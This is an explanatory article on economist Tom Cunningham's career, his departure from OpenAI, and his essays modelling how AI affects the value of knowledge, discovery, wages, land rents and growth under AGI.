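# Tom Cunningham's writing on the economics of AI and how to measure it

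## Who is Tom Cunningham, and why did he leave OpenAI?

Tom Cunningham is an economist who writes about the effects of artificial intelligence on knowledge, work, wages and growth, and about how to measure what AI systems can do. He works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and publishes long technical essays on his website. Before METR, he spent about two years at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He left in September 2025, and that December WIRED reported that limits on what OpenAI's economists could publish had frustrated him.

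### Career

According to his résumé, Cunningham took a philosophy degree at Otago in New Zealand and spent six years as a programmer and manager before turning to economics. He finished a doctorate in economics at the London School of Economics in 2012, held postdoctoral posts at Harvard and Tel Aviv, and then became an assistant professor at the Institute for International Economic Studies in Stockholm. In 2015 he moved to Facebook, where he was a research scientist for five years. He was a senior data scientist at Twitter in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 a resident fellow at the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on the safety of online platforms. OpenAI hired him as a data scientist that year, and in 2024 he moved to its economic research team, where he co-wrote the paper *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to METR, he now works on measuring AI abilities and on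 models of AI improving itself.

At the platforms he designed experiments, modelled how advertisers behave and worked on content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a platform removes or shows to fewer people. By his own account, the report of the congressional investigation into the 6 January riot quotes him extensively. His academic papers are about influences that people do not notice, or will not admit, when they make decisions. In his essays on AI he takes test cases from moderation and draws on his academic work for the idea that people know more than they can state.

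Cunningham's work often refers to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. It also refers to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score these models. METR's best-known measure is instead how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model solves half the time, as Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains.

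Three more terms come from economics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, excluding most unpaid work at home. An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, with both changes in percentages. If one percent more workers raise output by two thirds of a percent, the elasticity is two thirds. Gross complements are inputs that substitute poorly for each other. For example, an airline that buys ten times as many aircraft but hires no more pilots will carry few extra passengers.

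### The form of the essays

The site goes back to at least December 2017, with a post on unconscious influences. In 2023 Cunningham wrote about the suspension of prominent social media users (January), the ranking of posts by engagement (April) and the effect of AI on communication (June). He added an essay on imitation that October. After he left OpenAI, he posted notes from a conference on AI in October 2025 and a draft on the consequences of artificial general intelligence in April 2026.

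Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) is a good example of his more finished essays. It lists five ways in which a model that learns to predict people's answers could give better answers than they do. A model can average out the noise in individual answers. It can answer each question as the people who write about that subject would, like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It can interpolate between people who know different things. It can start with different priors, meaning assumptions about which patterns to expect, and so might find cycles in astronomical records that astronomers had missed. It can also learn, from enough human judgments, the tacit knowledge that people use without being conscious of it.

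Cunningham draws these mechanisms as curves through a handful of points and derives each one in a small formal model. The averaging result needs only arithmetic. If the true answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, each has a squared error of 100, while the average of their guesses has an error of zero. He says averaging lets a model beat the typical person, and combining specialists can let it beat the best single person across all questions. A stricter standard, which he calls "super-strong", requires the model to beat whichever human does best on each question. He thinks a model needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to meet it. He wrote in 2023 that he could not find much evidence of superhuman performance. The essay thanks five commenters by name, and its footnotes credit two of them with particular points.

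Other pages are much rougher. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists five things the field needs more of, including forecasts of economic effects and metrics of AI abilities. Cunningham felt bad about scolding others for work they had not done, so he added his own tentative guess under each heading. He marked the page as a draft, and he asks readers whether he has missed any forecasts. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), also a draft, is even less finished. Some sentences are missing their object ("Economists go through ."), and one heading has nothing under it. He asks readers to point out arguments he should already know, and adds that he would be "very happy to be talked out of these opinions". Claims in these drafts are positions he was trying out at the time, so anyone who cites them should give the date.

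Economists are clearly part of the audience. In 2025 Cunningham spoke at MIT, Wharton, Yale and Chicago Booth, gave a keynote at a Zurich conference on the economics of AI, and presented at the Bank of England and to Erik Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford. These invitations show interest in his research, but are only indirect evidence that economists read his blog. There is a more direct sign of readership in AI policy. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, discusses Plan A, a proposal for a verified international slowdown in AI research. It objects that the plan's economic model, in which growth reaches 50% in 2032, assumes away most frictions, and then turns to "a timely calibration by Tom Cunningham".

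### When AI helps the defender

In the imitation essay, Cunningham observes that for many tasks, in benchmarks and elsewhere, the ground truth (the standard that makes an answer right or wrong) is itself a human judgment. For example, a sentence means what people take it to mean. In content moderation, the ground truth is typically a majority vote among paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee. A computer can be more consistent than the raters, but it can't be used to show that all of them are wrong.

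A ceiling of that kind helps a platform trying to keep something out. Cunningham argued in a 2023 note, which he summarised two years later, that AI will favour the defender on "internal" properties of content, where human judgment is the ground truth, and the attacker on "external" properties, where the ground truth is external reality.

Nudity is an example of the internal kind. Suppose a platform bans nude pictures, has people label a large number of images, and trains a classifier to predict the labels. An attacker crops, filters or redraws a banned picture until it gets past the classifier. As the classifier comes closer to human perception, the attacker has to change the picture more. If the classifier's labels match the raters' on every image, any picture that gets through is one the raters wouldn't call nude, so it doesn't break the rule, even if the attacker used AI to produce a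 million variants.

Now take a platform that asks new users for a photograph of their passport. Whether the document is genuine depends on what the passport office issued, and nothing in the photograph settles that. Say that one submission in ten is a forgery. Let *f* be the probability that a forger sends a given image and *g* the probability that an honest user sends it. The chance that the image is forged is then

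0.1*f* / (0.1*f* + 0.9*g*).

When forgeries are crude, *f* and *g* differ greatly, and the platform can tell forgeries from real documents. When AI makes forgeries that look exactly like real documents, *f* equals *g* for every image and the expression is 0.1, which the platform knew before opening the file. A better classifier does not help, because the image holds no further information. If the platform rejects submissions based on the image alone, it turns away nine honest users for every forger.

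Practitioners' reports fit this division. Participants in a discussion summarised in the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* found that AI tools are fairly good at spotting nudity and other material that a moderator can assess without outside context, and far worse on misinformation and identity verification, which require it. The discussion offers only weak support for Cunningham's claim, because it describes how well the tools work now, while his claim is about the balance after both sides have improved.

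There are two reasons to hesitate over the argument. First, the defender has the advantage only in the limit, where the classifier matches human judgment even on pictures designed to fool it, which is much harder than matching it on ordinary pictures. The imitation essay itself cites Kiela and colleagues, who observed in 2021 that models with superhuman benchmark scores still "fail on simple challenge examples", and attackers look for exactly those examples. Second, a platform can use more than the content. It can query the issuing authority, check the account's history or ask for a payment card, each of which provides evidence from outside the photograph. The attacker's advantage therefore holds for content taken alone, and how far it extends depends on what other evidence the platform can get and at what cost.

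Cunningham wants a common theory for a longer list of contests, including ransomware, media manipulation and drone warfare. The closest work he knows of is a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker when investment levels are low and the defender when they are high. They predict who gains from how much the two sides invest, whereas he looks at what makes an answer correct, so the theories can disagree. If their result carries over to passport photographs, heavy investment in both forging and checking them should help the defender, but on Cunningham's account it should help the forger. Drone warfare hardly fits his scheme, since nobody is classifying content. He wrote in 2025 that he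 had seen very little engagement with the subject from economists.

### The departure from OpenAI

Most public information about why Cunningham left comes from WIRED's anonymous sources. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a summary of the WIRED report, he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources also said that at least one other member of the economic research team had left in recent months. Landymore, who also summarizes the report in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, writes that WIRED had four sources and paraphrases Cunningham's description as "propaganda arm", which is harsher than the wording eWeek quotes.

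Some of the sources also told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred to publicise favourable findings, such as one that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. An unnamed economist who had worked with OpenAI alleged that the company increasingly published work glorifying its own technology. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already said publicly when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard for him to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

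OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the work covers possible disruptions as well as benefits. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already written to staff on Slack after Cunningham left. According to Landymore, Kwon wanted OpenAI to "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. Kwon reasoned that people expect OpenAI "to take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world.

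These accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. A research programme can take on more topics while becoming more selective about which results it releases. Kwon's message is also consistent with the complaint, because a company that wants a solution to go with each hard finding will publish some findings late and others perhaps never. But neither summary of the WIRED report identifies a study that OpenAI blocked or altered. Landymore singles out, as an example of good news, a September 2025 report led by Chatterji on how people use ChatGPT. This is an awkward choice because Cunningham apparently co-wrote that report.

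Cunningham's own published pages add very little. His résumé gives the dates of the job but no reason for its end. In the conference notes he posted within weeks of leaving, he calls for explicit forecasts of what AI will do to wages and employment but does not mention his departure. In the April 2026 draft, he recalls that he "used to argue at OpenAI" that one can estimate the value of artificial labour from the demand for online labour, and that this demand did not seem enormous. He now doubts the comparison, because many well-paid people could clearly do their jobs over the internet. The argument he remembers making at the company was therefore for modest economic effects, and nothing in the draft suggests that anyone tried to stop him from making that argument or the opposite one.

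OpenAI has continued to recruit economists. Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, has joined Chatterji there, according to *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*, a post on the programmers' site dev.to. The post also lists a ten-member economic advisory council at Anthropic and a "director of AGI economics" at Google DeepMind, and argues that economists in such jobs have an incentive to produce findings that help their employers grow. That is a reasonable worry about any company's in-house research, but the post gives no example of this incentive changing a finding.

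## What do language models do to the value of knowledge?

In his 2023 essay on imitation, Cunningham modelled a computer that learns from what people write down. In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, Cunningham (2025) uses the same mathematics to ask who will consult a chatbot and what happens to people who earn their living from what they know. He treats a chatbot as a cheap way to get answers that somebody has already made public. The note, dated 24 September 2025, is unfinished, with several overlapping introductions and some paragraphs that stop at the word "UNFINISHED".

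### The knowledge-sharing model

In the simplest version, knowing the answer to one question tells you nothing about any other. You consult the chatbot if it knows the answer and you don't. A doctor will ask it a legal question but not a familiar medical one. Nobody gains by asking about the quirks of a clinic's own billing system, because no one has published anything about them. This assumes that users know which questions the chatbot can answer.

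Real questions overlap, so the fuller version lets people reason from one to another. A question is a list of features, each either 1 or −1. The true answer is a weighted sum of the features, and nobody knows the weights. Everyone starts by treating each weight as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². After seeing some questions with their answers, a person can work out the answer to any combination of those questions and has to guess at the rest. The expected squared error on a new question is

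σ² × (distance of the new question from the space spanned by the questions already seen)².

The space spanned by a set of questions is everything that one can build by scaling them and adding them together.

In an example with four features, weighted w₁ to w₄, the human has seen the answers to (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,−1,−1). Half the sum of those answers is w₁ + w₂, and half the difference is w₃ + w₄. The chatbot has seen the answers to (1,−1,1,−1) and (1,−1,−1,1), which give w₁ − w₂ and w₃ − w₄ in the same way. The answer to a new question, (1,−1,1,1), is w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + w₄. The human knows w₃ + w₄ but has no information about w₁ − w₂. The part of the question unfamiliar to the human is (1,−1,0,0), which has a squared length of 2, so the human's expected error is 2σ². The part unfamiliar to the chatbot is (0,0,1,1), so its expected error is also 2σ².

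However, the chatbot's estimate is exactly w₁ − w₂, so a human who hears it can add w₃ + w₄ and get the right answer. If the weights are 5, 2, 1 and 3, the human alone guesses 4 and the chatbot guesses 3, which add up to the true answer of 7. The human has to understand which part of the question the chatbot's number covers. Someone who just copied the 3 would do no better, on average, than someone who guessed alone.

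In the 2023 model, the LLM learned from people's beliefs and could pick up their mistakes. Cunningham concluded that LLMs give good answers only because most writers stick to subjects they understand. If two specialists wrote down guesses on every possible question, he conjectured, the LLM would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field. In the 2025 version, the LLM learns from true answers, which simplifies the algebra but leaves out one way an LLM can mislead people.

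### What should follow for work and wages

Cunningham expects novices to use chatbots more than experts, because more of their questions are new to them. He also expects people to use them more outside their own field, as when a doctor has a legal question. Use should be heavy in occupations where experience is valuable and where workers move easily between employers, since both suggest that similar questions keep coming up. He expects more use for public technologies than for proprietary ones, so a Python programmer should get more help than someone who maintains a company's private system.

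The predictions about wages come from trade theory. If people differ in productivity only because they know different things, a chatbot narrows the differences, much as a poor country catches up by adopting a rich country's technology. Average wages rise, the highest-paid lose some of their premium, and people buy less from one another. A tenant who once paid a solicitor £200 to check a lease might now use a chatbot, which moves the work into home production (work people do for themselves instead of buying it). Unless the solicitor finds other paid work, measured GDP falls, although the tenant is better off.

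### How people use chatbots

Cunningham helped produce the best-known evidence on this question, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The paper classifies a sample of conversations by purpose and topic, using an automated system. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. It covered only consumer accounts, and no researcher read the messages.

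By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, also divides messages by what the user wants. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted the chatbot to do something, such as draft a text, in 40%, and expressed feelings or played in 11%.

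These numbers fit the model in outline, since about half of the messages ask for something the user presumably did not know. They don't test its more specific claims, because the headline shares don't separate a tenant's question about a lease from a solicitor's. Chatterji and colleagues also found that educated people in highly paid professions are more likely to use ChatGPT for work. This is compatible with a theory about novices, because the theory compares people within a field, and experience is valuable in professional work. Writing, the most common use at work, is harder to reconcile with the model, because a manager who wants an email drafted often already knows what it should say.

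A survey of professional writers comes closer to a direct test. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) found that they used AI most for tasks outside their expertise and least for tasks within it, as Cunningham predicted. However, the data are self-reported, and the writers also relied on AI for repetitive tasks, which Cunningham's model does not explain.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that novices more often delegated tasks to the AI and copied its output, while experts more often broke a task up, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. The vector model implies the same pattern. Someone with relevant knowledge that the chatbot lacks should combine it with the chatbot's, even if that takes slightly more effort, and someone without such knowledge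 should delegate.

More recent usage data complicate the picture. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users. It finds that people are more than twice as likely to want a finished output at work as outside it, and that asking remains the largest category outside work. This compares two settings and does not show the change over time that the title suggests. A separate paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), tracked conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Information-seeking fell only modestly and delegation did not grow, but expressive conversations, which Cunningham's model does not cover, rose to roughly a fifth of the total.

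Samples also differ a great deal. Practical guidance makes up 28.8% of conversations in OpenAI's global data but only 14.7% of the Australian conversations analysed in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). OpenAI's figures leave out company accounts and its coding product, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*.

The claim about home production has some indirect support. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found from household web browsing records that people turn to ChatGPT while they are on sites for productive tasks, not entertainment. They also visit Wikipedia unusually little at those times, as one would expect if chatbots replace other sources of information. But the GDP prediction requires people to stop paying professionals, and browsing records can't show whether they do.

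### Do knowledge gaps shrink?

Several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews results showing that inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones, and that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between better and worse professional writers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that novices gained most among customer support agents. Yet Cunningham expects low use of AI in contact-centre work, because the answers aren't on the internet. The employer in that study got around this by using an assistant trained on its own successful agents' conversations. His prediction about the occupation was therefore too simple, but the result supports his mechanism, because the novices gained once the private knowledge was in the training data.

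Other experiments found the opposite. Management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. This cannot happen in the model, because users know what the chatbot knows and can ignore it when it has nothing to add. *Verified, not generated* points out that in the harmful cases the users themselves had to decide how much to rely on the AI. Judging a chatbot's advice takes knowledge too, and experts may have more of it.

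Anthropic (2026) raises a related possibility in its March report on how people use Claude. If people learn to use AI well through practice, early adopters, who are concentrated in rich countries and among knowledge workers, could pull further ahead. But use is also spreading, and NeuronFeed's summary of the same report notes a move towards lower-wage tasks and more personal questions, including some on home maintenance. All of this concerns performance or adoption, while the prediction that top wages will fall needs evidence on pay, because a narrower gap in output may not lead directly to a narrower gap in salaries.

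Cunningham concedes several limits of his model. It counts only accuracy, but people often ask a chatbot to do things they could easily do themselves, such as alphabetising a list, because it saves time. Some requests are for a poem or a picture that the user can judge but not make. Answers in the model are single numbers, while chatbots produce pages of text. He does not mention that the model also conflicts with his explanation, near the top of the note, of why LLMs have uneven abilities. There he says that they have more data than humans but extrapolate worse, while in the model humans and chatbots extrapolate by the same formula.

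### When the knowledge is new

The 2025 note covers only answers that somebody already has. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) calls models that supply such answers knowledge-sharing LLMs. He contrasts them with models that can find answers nobody had, because they are trained against real-world results such as whether a program runs faster. He regards the difference as a matter of degree and expected the second kind to dominate AI's effects in 2026.

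Asking ChatGPT a question once gets you roughly what an expert would say, and asking again adds little. But it may be worth using billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on an unsolved problem if many people can use the solution. A discovery is also worth far more to someone if nobody else has it. Cunningham therefore expected AI companies to use discoveries themselves or license them to partners, rather than offer every customer the means to make them. He quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, who said in January 2026 that "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created".

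A small model, which he offers as a sketch, shows who gains. There are L people, each with one unit of labour, and a single good. A recipe's cost is the labour it takes to make one unit. Call the lowest cost that anyone has c₁ and the second lowest c₂. The person with the best recipe hires everyone else, and has to pay them what the owner of the second-best recipe could offer. This gives

output = L / c₁

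profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂)(L − 1).

With 100 people, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1, output is 200. Each of the 99 hired workers makes two units and receives one, which leaves a profit of 99. The table shows what happens when people share or improve the recipe.

| Case | Output | Profit | Pay per hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 1 | 200 | 99 | 1 |
| Everyone learns the best recipe | 200 | 0 | 2 |
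| The same owner improves it to 0.25 | 400 | 297 | 1 |
| Someone else finds a recipe at 0.25 | 400 | 198 | 2 |

Sharing the recipe eliminates its owner's profit but doesn't change output. The effect of a better recipe on workers can depend on who discovers it. If the existing owner does, output doubles, but the other 99 people get none of the increase. If a newcomer does, competition from the owner of the old recipe, now the second best, doubles everyone's pay.

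Sharing knowledge adds nothing to output here, though it made people better off in the 2025 note, because the recipe model assumes that the owner can apply the recipe to other people's labour without limit. Cunningham calls this disembodied knowledge, as opposed to embodied knowledge, which improves only your own work. Suppose everyone had to work alone, and one person could make two units while the other 99 could make one each. Total output would be 101, and sharing the recipe would raise it to 200. He thinks chatbots mostly spread embodied knowledge, while discoveries are more often disembodied.

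### More data or more thinking

Cunningham (2025), in an August draft titled *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that whether the need for experiments will hold back AI's discoveries depends on the problem. Many people argue that it will, because an automated biologist still needs a laboratory. Cunningham pictures a search for the lowest point in a landscape that nobody can see. Each location is a design, such as a drug or a way of planting crops, and lower points are better designs. You learn a location's height only by trying the design.

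In a random landscape, the height of each point is independent of the others, so intelligence helps only with remembering where you have looked. Cunningham's examples include finding new species and mapping a genome. In a rugged landscape, nearby points resemble each other but distant ones don't, as in a random walk. A simple rule can make the best guess about an untried point using only its nearest tested neighbours. A regular landscape has an underlying structure, so every observation carries information about distant points, and a better reasoner can learn much more from the same data. He puts protein folding in this group.

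The vector model shows why a problem's structure matters. With p features, a person's average error over all possible questions is σ²(p − n), where n is the number of independent questions they have seen. If four features determine the answer, four independent observations are enough to answer every question. If a million features matter, thinking harder about four observations will barely help. Cunningham adds that many problems that looked high-dimensional turned out to have few underlying dimensions. This is encouraging for AI, but it also means we often can't tell whether a problem has few dimensions until someone finds them. Differences in structure may be one reason progress varies between fields. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports clear changes in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but not yet in optimising algorithms.

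The draft uses "rugged" in two ways. In an older introduction, which Cunningham left in place, AI could speed up discovery most in "rugged" fields such as medicine and chip design, unlike haircuts and cooking, where people already do nearly as well as anyone can. In the newer introduction, extra intelligence adds little on rugged landscapes. The newer version is the one to quote.

Cunningham applies the same picture to copyright. A model trained on 10,000 romance novels learns the genre's general patterns, and any one novel adds very little. He suggests that the value of each extra work falls roughly with the square root of the number of works, so payments for that extra value would be very small. In this example, each payment would be about one part in 20,000 of the total value, but all 10,000 together would come to half of it, so authors as a group could still have a large claim.

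### A dozen deep problems, and who keeps the answers

The 2026 essay also contains what Cunningham calls a "galaxy-brain theory" that the world's billion problems reduce to about a dozen deep ones. Planning a delivery schedule and a school timetable are both constraint-satisfaction problems, which involve finding an arrangement that breaks no rules. Forecasting sales and spotting fraud are both statistical inference. Solving a customer's problem would then mean translating it into a standard form and applying the best known method, which is cheap. Improving that method is expensive but helps everybody. He expects AI companies to put large amounts of computing power into the few standard problems and to race each other for patents. He adds that the exclusive rights might be wasteful if someone else would soon have made the discovery anyway.

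The theory probably claims too much. Computer scientists can translate a wide range of problems into one another, but a translation can discard the special structure that made a problem easy, and specialised methods often work better in practice. Factual questions also fit the theory poorly, as Cunningham partly recognises, because once you have collected every relevant document, only new facts will help.

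Events in 2026 are a first test of the prediction that companies will keep discoveries to themselves. In October OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying very large matrices, and in November it proved that the exponent, which sets how quickly the work grows with matrix size, can go no lower. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Also in October, OpenAI published algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, in slightly fewer steps than the standard n log n, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A great deal of software depends on these two operations. If there are a dozen deep problems, these are surely among them, and OpenAI gave its answers away. But secrecy might have earned it little, because results about very large inputs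 need not speed up ordinary programs.

By contrast, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. This knowledge is exclusive, but the danger of attacks explains the secrecy better than profit does. If both companies found the same weakness, neither would profit from it under the recipe model, because the best and second-best recipes would be equally good.

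The discoveries most relevant to the prediction are those a company uses privately to cut its own costs, and outsiders rarely hear about them. Cunningham cites two public reports that offer a glimpse. Google described using AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs repeatedly rewrite and test code, to improve its data-centre scheduling and chip design. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made one piece of code 427 times faster using an experimental set-up and 190 times faster using the standard one.

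## What happens to wages and growth if AI can do everything?

Cunningham's models of chatbots and discoveries still leave plenty of work for people. In notes on two workshops, published in autumn 2025, he complained that economists avoided a harder hypothetical, an AI that can do any work people can. One explanation, from an economist commenting on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, is that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors play safe, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

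Cunningham's main examples were two forecasts from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected it to add 1 point a year according to Cunningham, but *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives their figure as 0.7. Both forecasts account for existing AI spreading through the economy but effectively assume that it never improves.

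In October 2025 Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allowed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh forecast that GDP would triple over 15 years. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch, full automation arrives in 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold. Wages rise at first and later collapse in both forecasts, though Cunningham's earlier workshop notes listed Korinek and Suh's paper among the reassuring ones. To get more forecasts, he suggested paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write five explicit pages each, with prizes for the best.

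The workshop notes also warn that GDP will miss much of AI's effect. Someone who repairs a garage door with a chatbot's advice instead of paying for the repair lowers GDP, as does the tenant who no longer pays a solicitor. GDP also values services at their price, so free advice adds nothing to it, however useful. Slow GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do little. But GDP would still show the growth if an economy doubled its output of houses and cars every year.

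### Why wages might hold up

Economists who expect wages to survive AGI often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work for which they give up the least. Noah Smith gives an example in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The AI is the better doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human keeps the job.

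Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion from prices. They show that average wages rise if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the idea to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon and sets out his simpler version. One unit of output takes *a* hours of labour at wage *w*, and *b* units of capital, each costing 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate. Competition makes the cost equal to the price, which is 1:

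*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *r* is 10%, the wage is 0.9. A technology that cuts only *a* to 0.4 raises the wage to 1.125, and one that cuts only *b* to 0.4 raises it to 1.12. Workers get the whole gain because savers supply as much capital as anyone wants at 10%, and labour is the only input that cannot grow. In a comment under the post, the economist Ben Moll says he and two colleagues have shown that this result fails when capital is harder to supply.

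One of those colleagues, Pascual Restrepo, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that computers can do all work but that computing power is limited. A worker is then worth the computing power they save. He proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers were sent to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would increase total output, which is impossible if a competitive economy already uses everyone efficiently.

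Workers' share of income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps growing and human labour does not. If computing power is plentiful and the transition is limited by algorithms, the wage for a skill also drops suddenly when AI masters the last task that needed it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers already earn wages in a partly automated economy.

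### Competing for land

Cunningham's answer to the reassuring view is that people and machines compete for a fixed factor, an input such as land whose supply cannot grow. His model is

Y = (N^ρ + (L + C)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, N is land, L is human labour and C is computers. One computer does exactly what one worker does, so only their sum matters. The number ρ sets how easily labour can replace land. At ρ = −1 they are gross complements, and the formula simplifies to

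Y = 1 / (1/N + 1/(L + C)).

The wage is the extra output from a little more labour, which works out at Y²/(L + C)². Land's rent, by the same logic, is Y²/N². With one unit each of land and human labour, more computers have these effects:

| Computers | Output | Wage | Rent | Land's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 91% |

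Output nearly doubles while the wage falls by 97%. Comparative advantage doesn't keep wages up, because there is only one kind of work and computers do it just as well as people. Everyone can still find a job, but it may not pay enough to cover rent.

Restrepo concedes that his proof "breaks down" when other resources are finite, since workers in the zone without AI would need land too. He adds that wages and land rents together must still rise, and in the table they go from 0.50 to 0.83. If every worker owned an equal plot, or the government taxed rent and shared it out, everyone would gain. Cunningham's bleak result requires that few people own the land, that nobody redistributes the rent, and that customers don't care whether a human made what they buy.

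Smith's position is closer to this than his title suggests. He writes in Noahpinion that comparative advantage protects workers only if something limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of computing power. Horses were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but the land for their stables became more valuable for other uses. He thinks the real danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need, and he favours limits on data centres.

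How far wages fall also depends on whether the supply of land is fixed. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. A contributor to the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* goes further, arguing that AGIs would design around any scarce component and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. In the table's last row, ten times as much usable land would bring the wage back to 0.25. Wages would also fall less if labour could replace land easily. With ρ = 0.5, nine computers would cut the wage only from 2 to 1.3, and no number of computers could push it below 1.

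Cunningham qualifies the result for an economy with two sectors, where the value of a wage depends on what it buys. Suppose one sector grows food on land and the other produces software with only labour or computers. An hour's work still buys as much software as before, but much less food. People who spend most of their pay on food and rent would be poorer, even if they could afford all the software they wanted.

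### Taking AGI literally

In his April 2026 draft, Cunningham says he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks this might happen and that, if it did, things would "go bananas". He expected his economist friends to find the idea obviously wrong and his AI friends to find it obviously right.

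The draft starts with 100 million AGIs, each equal to one worker, and their number doubles every year. This is roughly how many chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 he expects to exist in 2030. He puts them all in the United States, so that its effective labour force roughly doubles each year, and uses a standard production function:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. He says output would rise by one third a year before capital responds. In fact, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59, an increase of 59%, so the slip understates his case. Growth would start more slowly, however, because the human workers don't double. With about 165 million of them, going from 100 million to 200 million AGIs raises total labour by 38% and output by 24%. As capital catches up and AGIs come to outnumber people, output would approach a doubling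 every year.

The timing of the explosion depends heavily on the assumption that one chip equals one worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while an H100 manages about 10^15, so matching one worker would take ten to a thousand chips. Since the number of chips doubles yearly, this would delay the explosion by three to ten years. However, counting a brain's operations is a crude guide to what an AI needs to do a job.

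Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. In his land model, with ρ = −1 and one unit of land, output can never exceed 1, which is only twice its starting level. Output therefore explodes and wages collapse at different stages. While land is plentiful, output can double every year, and wages fall only if capital lags behind labour. When land runs short, wages collapse, but by then growth is nearly over. How rich the world becomes before that point depends on how much output the available land and energy can support.

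The draft also answers the objection that new technology takes decades to spread. Suppose potential output doubles every year, and actual output closes 3.4% of the gap between them each year, which is a half-life of 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output is about 2.9 times its own. Actual output is by then growing by 55% a year, and its growth rate continues to rise towards 100%.

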